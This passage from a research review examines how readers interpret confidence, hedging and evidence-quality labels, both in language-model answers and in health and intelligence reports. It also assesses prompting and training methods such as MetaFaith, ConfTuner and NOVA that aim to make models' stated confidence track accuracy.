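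People relied less on replies that began with a hedge, but the size of the drop depended on the language. The same speakers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English. Hedging is more common in Japanese, and GPT-4o did it often too, using weak expressions in 59% of its Japanese replies when prompted to show how certain it was. Readers can easily treat a phrase that appears in most replies as politeness. So even a correct translation of an English evidence label could affect readers differently.

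Confident wording also came with very different error rates, which readers can't learn from the phrase itself. When the models used strong expressions, such as "I am 100% sure", GPT-4o was wrong 15% of the time on average, and Llama 3.1 8B was wrong 49% of the time. GPT-4o's rate was 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

Answers with no expression of certainty got even more trust than confident ones. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021) found something similar with health information in *The effects of quality of evidence communication*. They showed 1,191 Americans a graphic in which eye protection lowered the chance of Covid-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. Some versions described the quality of the evidence as high, some as low, and some didn't mention it. Participants then rated the information and the protection from 1 to 7.

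| Quality of evidence | Trustworthiness of the information | Effectiveness of eye protection |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 4.07 | 4.11 |
| No label | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| "High" | 4.68 | 4.65 |

Scores were significantly higher without a label than with the label "low", but not significantly different from those with the label "high". Schneider and colleagues conclude that people respond to unlabelled evidence as if it were high quality. This is slightly too strong, because the unlabelled scores lie about two thirds of the way from "low" to "high". The researchers also suggest that people may assume unlabelled evidence is of middling quality and react more strongly to bad news than to good.

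A partly labelled summary could mislead people. If a model marks three claims out of ten as "low" and leaves the rest blank, many readers will probably assume the other seven are well supported, even if the model never rated them.

### What people think a rating describes

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools at least weekly. The researchers, several of whom worked at Meta at the time, showed the participants mock-ups of a chatbot that answered a medical question and gave its confidence as a label or percentage.

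All eight thought it would be useful to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what confidence meant. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One said it suggested that the answer was "100% accurate to what the source said", which is retrieval support. Another thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer ("you double-checked, you verified"), so she saw no need to check it herself.

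Several people switched between meanings during the same interview. Eight interviews can't show how common each meaning is, but they show that the same label can suggest to one person that a claim is true and to another that a source supports it. A pop-up in one of the mock-ups added a third meaning by explaining that the rating was based on the quality of the sources.

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 people, who each saw a right or wrong answer to a question about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some also saw a confidence label, a percentage or information about sources, and others saw no indicator. The indicators slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the indicator. In a separate survey of 1,000 American AI users, most said they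 checked at least some answers, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting the sources rather than by using the AI's stated confidence.

### Confidence taken for probability

Intelligence reports are supposed to state confidence separately from probability. Suppose an analyst calls an attack "likely", and a reader takes this to mean about 70%. If the analyst has high confidence, the reader might put the true chance between 60 and 80%. Low confidence should widen that range, perhaps to 45 to 90%, but leave the best estimate at about 70%.

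Irwin and Mandel (2022), in *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, tested whether people read the terms this way. Their two experiments had 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts. Changing the confidence level moved people's estimates up or down more than it changed the width of their ranges. In the example, such a reader might lower the 70% to 55% and keep a range of about the same width around it. The analysts, who are supposed to use these terms in their work, also confused the two ideas.

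A reader who distrusts a judgment because its evidence is thin, and moves back towards their earlier opinion, has some justification. Jackisch's proposal for intelligence estimates treats low confidence in much the same way, as a reason to pull an estimate towards the base rate. But the analyst may already have allowed for the thin evidence by choosing "likely" instead of "almost certain", in which case the reader discounts the judgment a second time. The same could happen when a model writes that a drug "may" help and then adds "Evidence: low".

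Defining the terms more precisely doesn't necessarily help. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) gave people descriptions of three overseas military operations, with analysts' judgments about each. Participants estimated the probabilities and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. Some saw a table that translated phrases such as "likely" into numbers, and others saw the numbers in the text. Both formats helped people interpret the probability phrases but not the confidence levels, even when the numerical range changed with the level of confidence.

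### One word, many numbers

Readers can interpret even a phrase that only describes probability in very different ways. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, studied people who read eight sentences from a report by the climate panel with the panel's table of official meanings in front of them. Only 27% of readers' best estimates in Britain and 25% in Australia fell within the official range for the phrase.

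The researchers used answers from an American sample to work out where people naturally draw the boundaries between phrases.

| Phrase | Official meaning | Range based on readers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 0–15% |

The new ranges matched 50% of the British estimates and 45% of the Australian ones. They did better than the panel's ranges largely because people take "very likely" and "very unlikely" to be less extreme than the panel intends. But at least half of the estimates in each group still fell outside the new ranges, so no single set would suit everyone.

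Ho and colleagues also built ranges from the judgments of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested them on 27 British analysts. These ranges again worked better than the official American and British definitions. The American and British definitions gave different ranges for every phrase, although the two countries' agencies work closely together.

Intelligence analysts can disagree with one another just as much. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets a chart linking twelve people to an insurgent group. Each link was labelled with a phrase expressing likelihood, and the participants estimated the chance that the person was a member. On average, the highest and lowest estimates for a phrase were 64 percentage points apart. Estimates for "remote chance", which officially means at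 most 5% in Britain, ranged from 5% to 65%. The typical estimate was 30%, compared with 10% for "highly unlikely". English was not the participants' first language, which may explain some of the confusion.

People were more consistent with themselves than with each other. Four phrases appeared twice, and people gave the same number both times in 84% of cases. They could see both links on the same chart, so some may have copied their earlier answer. Still, many readers seem to have one fairly fixed number in mind for a phrase and not to realise that other readers have a different one.

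Even that number may not be very stable. When Irwin and Mandel asked for a best estimate and for the lowest and highest plausible values, with other tasks in between, about a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the other participants gave numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" that contradicted each other.

Dhami and colleagues also tried replacing the words with lines of varying darkness or thickness, but estimates still differed widely. Without instructions, some people read the scale backwards. About 81% took darker lines to mean a higher probability, and 93% interpreted thicker lines the same way. A research tool that shows evidence strength as a shaded badge would at least need a key.

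A three-step scale leaves less room for disagreement, but people still disagree. Rathi and colleagues had three people per language sort GPT-4o's expressions into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin. They disagreed mostly over moderate and strong, while nearly everyone recognised a weak expression. If evidence labels work the same way, "low" may be the clearest of the three.

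The subject of a claim can also change what a phrase means to readers. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites research in which people took the climate panel's phrases to mean higher probabilities when the outcome was severe. A "high" rating might therefore sound stronger on a claim about cancer risk than on one about a museum's opening date.

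Putting numbers beside the words helps readers understand them as intended. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment. Their interpretations were closer to the intended meaning when the probability phrases had number ranges in brackets, or when the ranges replaced the phrases. Ho and colleagues' participants also had numbers, but in a separate table.

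For a language model, someone would first have to find out which numbers to print. Liu, Zong and colleagues found that a model's accuracy when it uses a given phrase changes from one set of questions to another. Printing "high (85–95%)" without testing that range on similar questions would lead readers to agree on a meaning that might be wrong.

### Does "low certainty" mean a small effect?

A treatment can have a large effect supported by weak evidence, or a tiny effect supported by excellent evidence. Cochrane's suggested wording, reproduced in *There is life beyond the statistical significance*, expresses effect size and certainty separately. If a treatment has a large effect on strokes, for example, it "results in a large reduction" when certainty is high and "probably results in a large reduction" when certainty is moderate. Because the wording uses "probably" to express the certainty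 of the evidence, it is understandable for readers to take moderate certainty to be a probability.

Schneider and colleagues' trials suggest that certainty labels affect how large people think a benefit is. In an earlier trial with 949 people, those who saw "low" rated the effectiveness of eye protection 4.16 out of 7, and those who saw "high" rated it 4.64, although the infection figures were identical. The "low" group was also less willing to wear it, but this difference was smaller and not significant in the second trial.

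These readers may not have misunderstood anything. They were asked how effective they thought eye protection was, and someone who doubts an impressive figure may reasonably expect the real benefit to be smaller. Separate questions about what the study had found and what readers believed would have shown whether they confused the certainty of the evidence with the size of the benefit. Their average rating was also close to the middle of the scale, so as a group they didn't take "low" to mean that eye protection was useless.

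*Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) found less sign of such confusion. The study analysed answers from 995 people in the United States and Norway who read a summary of a trial on whether wearing glasses prevents Covid-19. Some summaries described the uncertainty in GRADE's language, some in plainer language, and some not at all. Neither wording clearly changed how large people thought the benefit was. Each group had only about 70 to 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. In Norway, most versions that described the uncertainty made people less interested in wearing glasses during a surge in cases. These readers may have become more cautious without deciding that the benefit was small.

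Far fewer people understood how uncertain the evidence was. The correct answer was "mixed but more unsure than sure", and these are the shares who chose it when the summary gave no margin of error:

| Description of uncertainty | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 42% |
| GRADE language | 33% | 42% |
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |

Across both countries, only plain language clearly improved understanding compared with saying nothing. Adding a margin of error to the plain language made understanding worse, because more people then chose "very unsure". The margin of error helped some people understand how precise the estimate was, but 73% of those who saw it still got the question about precision wrong. A model that copied GRADE's wording exactly might therefore mislead most readers, even if every rating was correct.

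There is less evidence on whether readers take "low certainty" to mean "probably false". In *Co-design workshops to develop evidence synthesis summary formats*, one participant warned that people can misinterpret GRADE, since very low certainty "doesn't necessarily mean it doesn't work". This is one person's experience and doesn't show how often readers make the mistake. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that probability words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability. If evidence labels do the same, some readers may take "low" as advice to ignore a claim, without deciding whether it is false.

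### A familiar label from a new source

The graphic that Schneider and colleagues adapted came from a medical journal, and its labels followed GRADE. A chatbot can print the same words without examining any studies. The interviewee who thought high confidence meant "you double-checked" assumed the chatbot had done the kind of work a review panel does.

None of these experiments compared people's responses to the same label from a medical panel and from a language model, so we don't know how many readers would treat the two alike. If they do, a model's label could influence them even when it contains no information. In Schneider and colleagues' trials, the word "low" reduced perceived effectiveness by about half a point compared with "high", without any explanation of what was wrong with the evidence. Tayebi Arasteh found that the grades smaller models gave to single medical findings were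 about as informative as shuffled ones, so a reader who trusted them as much as a panel's grades would be changing their mind almost at random.

### When readers can tell the ideas apart

Readers understand confidence labels better when they learn why a judgment is uncertain. In Duke's third experiment, 510 people again read about military operations, and some also learned the source of the analyst's uncertainty. Among those who did, approval of an operation corresponded more closely to the analyst's confidence level. Participants in Friedman and Zeckhauser's experiments could also tell different kinds of confidence apart when the researchers described each one separately.

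People in those experiments had a description of the evidence, whereas readers of a bare label have to guess what it is based on. A model could label the opening date of the Marley museum just "medium", or it could write that a newspaper reported the opening the day after it happened but Wikipedia gives two different years. The description would tell readers why the date is in doubt, and they could check the newspaper themselves.

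## Attempts to make the ratings more informative

The easiest remedy is to measure how often answers with each label are right and tell readers the result. In the example of 300 answers, printing "high (about 70%)" and similar rates for the other labels would remove the calibration error, but AUROC would stay at 0.57 and readers still couldn't tell which of the high answers were wrong.

The audit's own figures are uncertain too:

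| Label | Correct in the audit | 95% interval for the true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| High | 140 of 200 | 63–76% |
| Medium | 42 of 70 | 48–71% |
| Low | 15 of 30 | 33–67% |

The high answers are probably more accurate than the low ones, but the audit can't establish where "medium" ranks. Measuring the accuracy of "low" to within five percentage points would take about 385 low answers. Only one answer in ten gets that label, so a random sample would need nearly 4,000 answers. Checking a fixed number of answers for each label would take much less work. Even then, the figures would hold only for similar questions, as Liu, Zong and colleagues found.

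### Treating a phrase as a range of probabilities

Printing "about 70%" also gives a single number to a word that readers interpret in many ways. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2025) instead represents each phrase by a distribution, a curve that shows how much weight each probability gets. The curve for "maybe" could peak at 50% and fall towards 0 and 100%. An answer marked "maybe" then counts mostly towards the confidence levels near 50% in the calculation of calibration error, and a little towards those further away.

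Their method then works out which phrases to swap. For each pair, it calculates how much the calibration error would change if one phrase replaced the other. It then finds the replacements that lower the error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. For example, it might recommend changing 30% of the uses of "likely" to "maybe". That corrects the average, but it doesn't specify which 30% to change, and choosing at random could make the wording a worse guide to individual answers. The researchers chose settings that minimize these partial replacements.

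The first test of this method was on radiologists. It used 2,662 chest X-ray reports and treated the matching CT reports as the truth. For fluid in the lungs, the resulting advice was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". A radiologist can follow that advice more easily than a formula for adjusting percentages, but the study didn't test whether they would follow it.

The language models in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* chose from 12 phrases whose meanings GPT-4o had supplied. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, swapping phrases greatly reduced the calibration error:

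| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Brier score after | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22 points | 10 points | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25 points | 4 points | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28 points | 7 points | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The last two columns are nearly the same, so readers could learn little more from the corrected phrases than that the model gets about a third of these questions right. On science exam questions, GPT-4o and Claude were already well calibrated and got slightly worse with the correction, while Gemini's error fell from 17 points to 6. Standard numerical corrections did about as well overall.

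Calibration also depends on whose definitions of the phrases are used. It was better with GPT-4o's definitions than with definitions from a survey of people. A model that is well calibrated by GPT-4o's definitions could still mislead human readers, who may understand the phrases differently.

### Changing the wording with a prompt

In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) tried to improve a model's hedging with instructions alone. They had GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet write prompts that describe the model as good at sensing when it might be wrong and give it examples of hedges. They then measured the gap between how decisive each claim sounded, from 0 to 1, and how consistently the model repeated it in 20 further answers. The score is one minus this gap, averaged so that all levels of consistency count equally.

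Across 14 models and ten sets of questions, the prompts raised a model's average score by up to 0.24 over a basic request to express uncertainty, and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers also tested the hedging examples without the description of self-awareness. These are the scores on one set of factual questions, with ranges where the two prompt-writing models gave different results:

| Model | Basic request | Examples of hedges only | Full prompt |
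|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Liu, Yona and colleagues call the description of self-awareness crucial, but the examples alone produced between half and three quarters of the gain.

The score is also easy to raise without better judgment. A model can go from 0.5 to 0.75 by always sounding half certain instead of fully certain, because its tone is then only 0.25 away from its consistency on average. No result in the table is higher than 0.75. Some of the improvement could have come from hedging everything more, which wouldn't help anyone decide which claims to check. Human judges preferred the new answers to those from the basic request 83% of the time, but a preference for more cautious answers would produce the same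 result.

Unlike most other methods, MetaFaith rewards wording that matches consistency rather than correctness. Two methods designed to match confidence to correctness lowered GPT-4o mini's score on this measure from 0.57 to 0.21 and 0.13.

### Choosing the hedge by rule

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses hedges instead of leaving the choice to the model. The system estimates how likely an answer is to be right, for instance from how well 20 sampled answers agree. It corrects the estimate using questions with known answers, then looks up the five hedges that best match the corrected figure. Another model uses these hedges to rewrite the answer.

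With five open models, this worked better than asking the model to hedge. In a closer comparison, the rewriting model received the same corrected figure but chose its own words. The looked-up hedges conveyed the figure more reliably than the model's own wording and had a lower calibration error. Both methods preserved the original content about equally well.

However, the "readers" who judged the wording were three small language models, which had also supplied the ratings for the list of hedges. This gave the looked-up hedges an advantage, because the system had chosen them to suit these judges. Yeh and colleagues did check the judges against people's ratings of other hedged sentences, but a test in which people read the rewritten answers would be more convincing.

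The correction also transferred to other sets of questions. The table shows how much it reduced calibration error when the system used agreement between sampled answers:

| Correction learned on | Tested on MMLU (exams) | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | Tested on TruthfulQA (misconceptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

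The correction learned from TruthfulQA worked better on MMLU than the one learned from MMLU itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that a set with a stronger bias produces a stronger correction. It helps only when the models err in the same direction on both sets, because a correction learned from overconfident answers would make underconfidence worse.

### Training models to give better ratings

In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained three small open models to state more accurate confidence percentages, using a version of the Brier score as the penalty. A model that is right 70% of the time on a certain kind of question gets an average penalty of 0.21 if it says 70%, 0.25 if it says 50% and 0.30 if it says 100%, so it does best by stating its true accuracy. Training took about four minutes and used 2,000 of HotpotQA's multi-article questions.

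The researchers then asked for labels of high, medium or low, which the training had not used. Of the training studies here, this one comes closest to testing the ratings that users see. The table gives the AUROC of the labels. The last two columns are averages over four sets of questions that were not in the training.

| Model | HotpotQA before | HotpotQA after | Other sets before | Other sets after |
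|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Before training, the labels were little better than chance. Training improved them on unfamiliar questions too, though only about half as much as on HotpotQA. The better of two earlier training methods raised the average AUROC by less than 0.03. Results still varied by subject, and on one set of yes-or-no questions the trained Ministral scored 0.50, the same as if it had given every answer the same label.

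ConfTuner's gains show that a model can learn to give more informative labels. They don't show that the labels track evidence, because the training rewarded only correctness and the models had no sources to assess.

### A planned failure and a later success

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports one failed and one partly successful attempt to train Gemma 3 4B to state its confidence. The author, Jon-Paul Cacioli, registered the method and the criteria for success in advance. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it should learn to state, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. To avoid training on false answers, Cacioli planned to keep only the questions whose most common answer was right, which left 1,107.

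On 1,000 new questions, AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. Under the registered rules, this result meant stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples, so Gemma learned to state very high confidence almost every time.

Cacioli then restored the other 893 questions and trained the model again. AUROC on the same 1,000 test questions rose to 0.77. Gemma now gave 95% confidence to about half its answers, of which 77% were right, and 5% confidence to the rest, of which 22% were right. A control version, trained with the confidence targets shuffled, had an AUROC of 0.50, so the improvement depended on correct targets. Accuracy again fell to 50%, which suggests that training on false answers did not cause the drop.

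On MMLU exam questions, which were not part of the training, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy apparently rose from 54% to 77%, but the trained model wrote its answers in a different format, which needed a different marking program. We can't tell from the control whether the format mattered, because the marking program could parse only 66 of the control's 498 replies.

The failure is good evidence against the original recipe because Cacioli had committed to the test beforehand. The revised recipe's success is weaker evidence, since it came from a single run on one model, after he had seen what went wrong. A new registered test would show whether the success can be repeated. Both results support the idea that a model can't learn when to give a "low" rating from examples that are nearly all "high".

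### Training with unreliable documents

Models that use search results also need training to handle irrelevant and false pages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, trained four open models to judge whether each passage answers the question, then whether the passages agree, before giving an answer and a confidence percentage. The models learned to ignore irrelevant passages. If the passages conflicted or none was useful, they were supposed to use their own knowledge.

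About 2,000 training examples came from HotpotQA. These are the averages over four models and four sets of questions:

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 41 points | 0.66 |
| The same rules in a prompt, no training | 35 points | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 41 points | 0.65 |
| Training that includes judgments of the passages | 30 points | 0.73 |

Training on confidence alone brought no improvement on average, while adding the judgments of the passages helped all four models. But the version without those judgments also left out the written reasoning, so some of the gain may have come from reasoning in general. Liu, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that better judgment of the passages is the only cause of the gain.

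The method also worked with passages from another search system, where ECE fell from 49 to 30 points. The gain in AUROC ranged from 0.20 for Llama to almost nothing for one of the DeepSeek models. An ECE of 30 points is still poor, and all the questions were short and factual.

NOVA's confidence percentage is meant to track whether the answer is correct rather than whether the retrieved passages support it. A model that found no useful passages could still be right to state 95% confidence if it remembered the answer, but its separate judgments of the passages would show the reader that none of them contained it.

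### Confidence scores in generated reports

Research tools apply ratings to whole reports, for which nobody has a list of correct answers. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that divides a topic into smaller questions, searches for answers and attaches confidence scores to its claims. According to the paper, the score reflects how well the evidence gathered so far supports a conclusion, rather than the probability that the final answer is right.

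When tested against correctness on a set of difficult search questions, the score had a normalised calibration error of 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The difference is small, and the error is still large. A separate test graded full reports on how comprehensive, insightful and readable they were, and on how well they followed the instructions. None of these grades depends on whether the claims marked as well supported really were.

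Yuan and colleagues also observe that the agent gave higher scores to claims based on figures or scientific facts and lower ones to claims about philosophy or policy. The agent could do this by recognising the topic, without assessing the evidence. They say that the system significantly increases users' trust, but their experiments include no test with users, and more trust would be an improvement only if the scores were reliable.

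One of their examples gives a reason for doubt. The agent searched for the investment principles of Duan Yongping, a Chinese businessman, and gave a confidence of 3 after seeing the search results. It then opened one of the pages and raised its confidence to 8, although the only text it retrieved was a sentence already in the search results. The agent had reasoned about the results in between, which may explain part of the rise, but it had gained no new evidence.

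In this system, the search model does the research and GPT-4o then writes the report. GPT-4o could make a claim stronger but keep the score that belonged to a weaker version, so any check of these scores against the cited pages would need to use the report's final wording.

### One label or several

A tool could avoid some of this confusion by reporting the chance that a claim is true, the quality of its sources and its support in the retrieved documents separately. Good ratings would then look like this:

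| Claim | Chance of being true | Source quality | Document support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Marley museum opened in 1986, citing the Gleaner's report | High | High | High |
| The same claim, from memory | High | No sources | None |
| A wrong date, copied correctly from a personal blog | Low | Low | High |
| There is no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction, citing the hall's own list | Low | High | None |

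If each claim had only one label, "medium" could describe any of the last three rows, but a reader should respond to each differently. The second claim needs a source, the third needs a better source, and the fourth needs someone to read the page it cites.

No study described here compared all three separate ratings with one combined label. NOVA comes closest, but it measured whether judging the documents improved the confidence percentage, not whether readers benefited from seeing both the judgments and the percentage. A model could easily fill in all three fields with the same word, so a test would need to include claims like those in the table, for which the three correct ratings differ.

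Software could also compute each rating from stated rules instead of letting the model choose it. For example, document support might be rated "high" only if a passage states the whole claim and no passage contradicts it. The model would still have to judge the passages, and the rules couldn't correct a wrong judgment. But readers could see which condition had failed and check it themselves.

The evidence for computed ratings is mixed. In Yeh and colleagues' study, looked-up hedges did better than freely chosen ones, but the study used judges that favoured looked-up hedges. Applying the official risk-of-bias rules to Claude's detailed answers helped in only one of Huang and colleagues' two groups of trials.

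Miao and Ungar combined the two approaches. They steered the model until its stated confidence matched the estimate from their accuracy probe, and report that this improved calibration four- to sevenfold. But the software could print the probe's estimate directly, without steering the model. Either way, the rating would be only as good as the probe, which estimates accuracy and does not assess sources.
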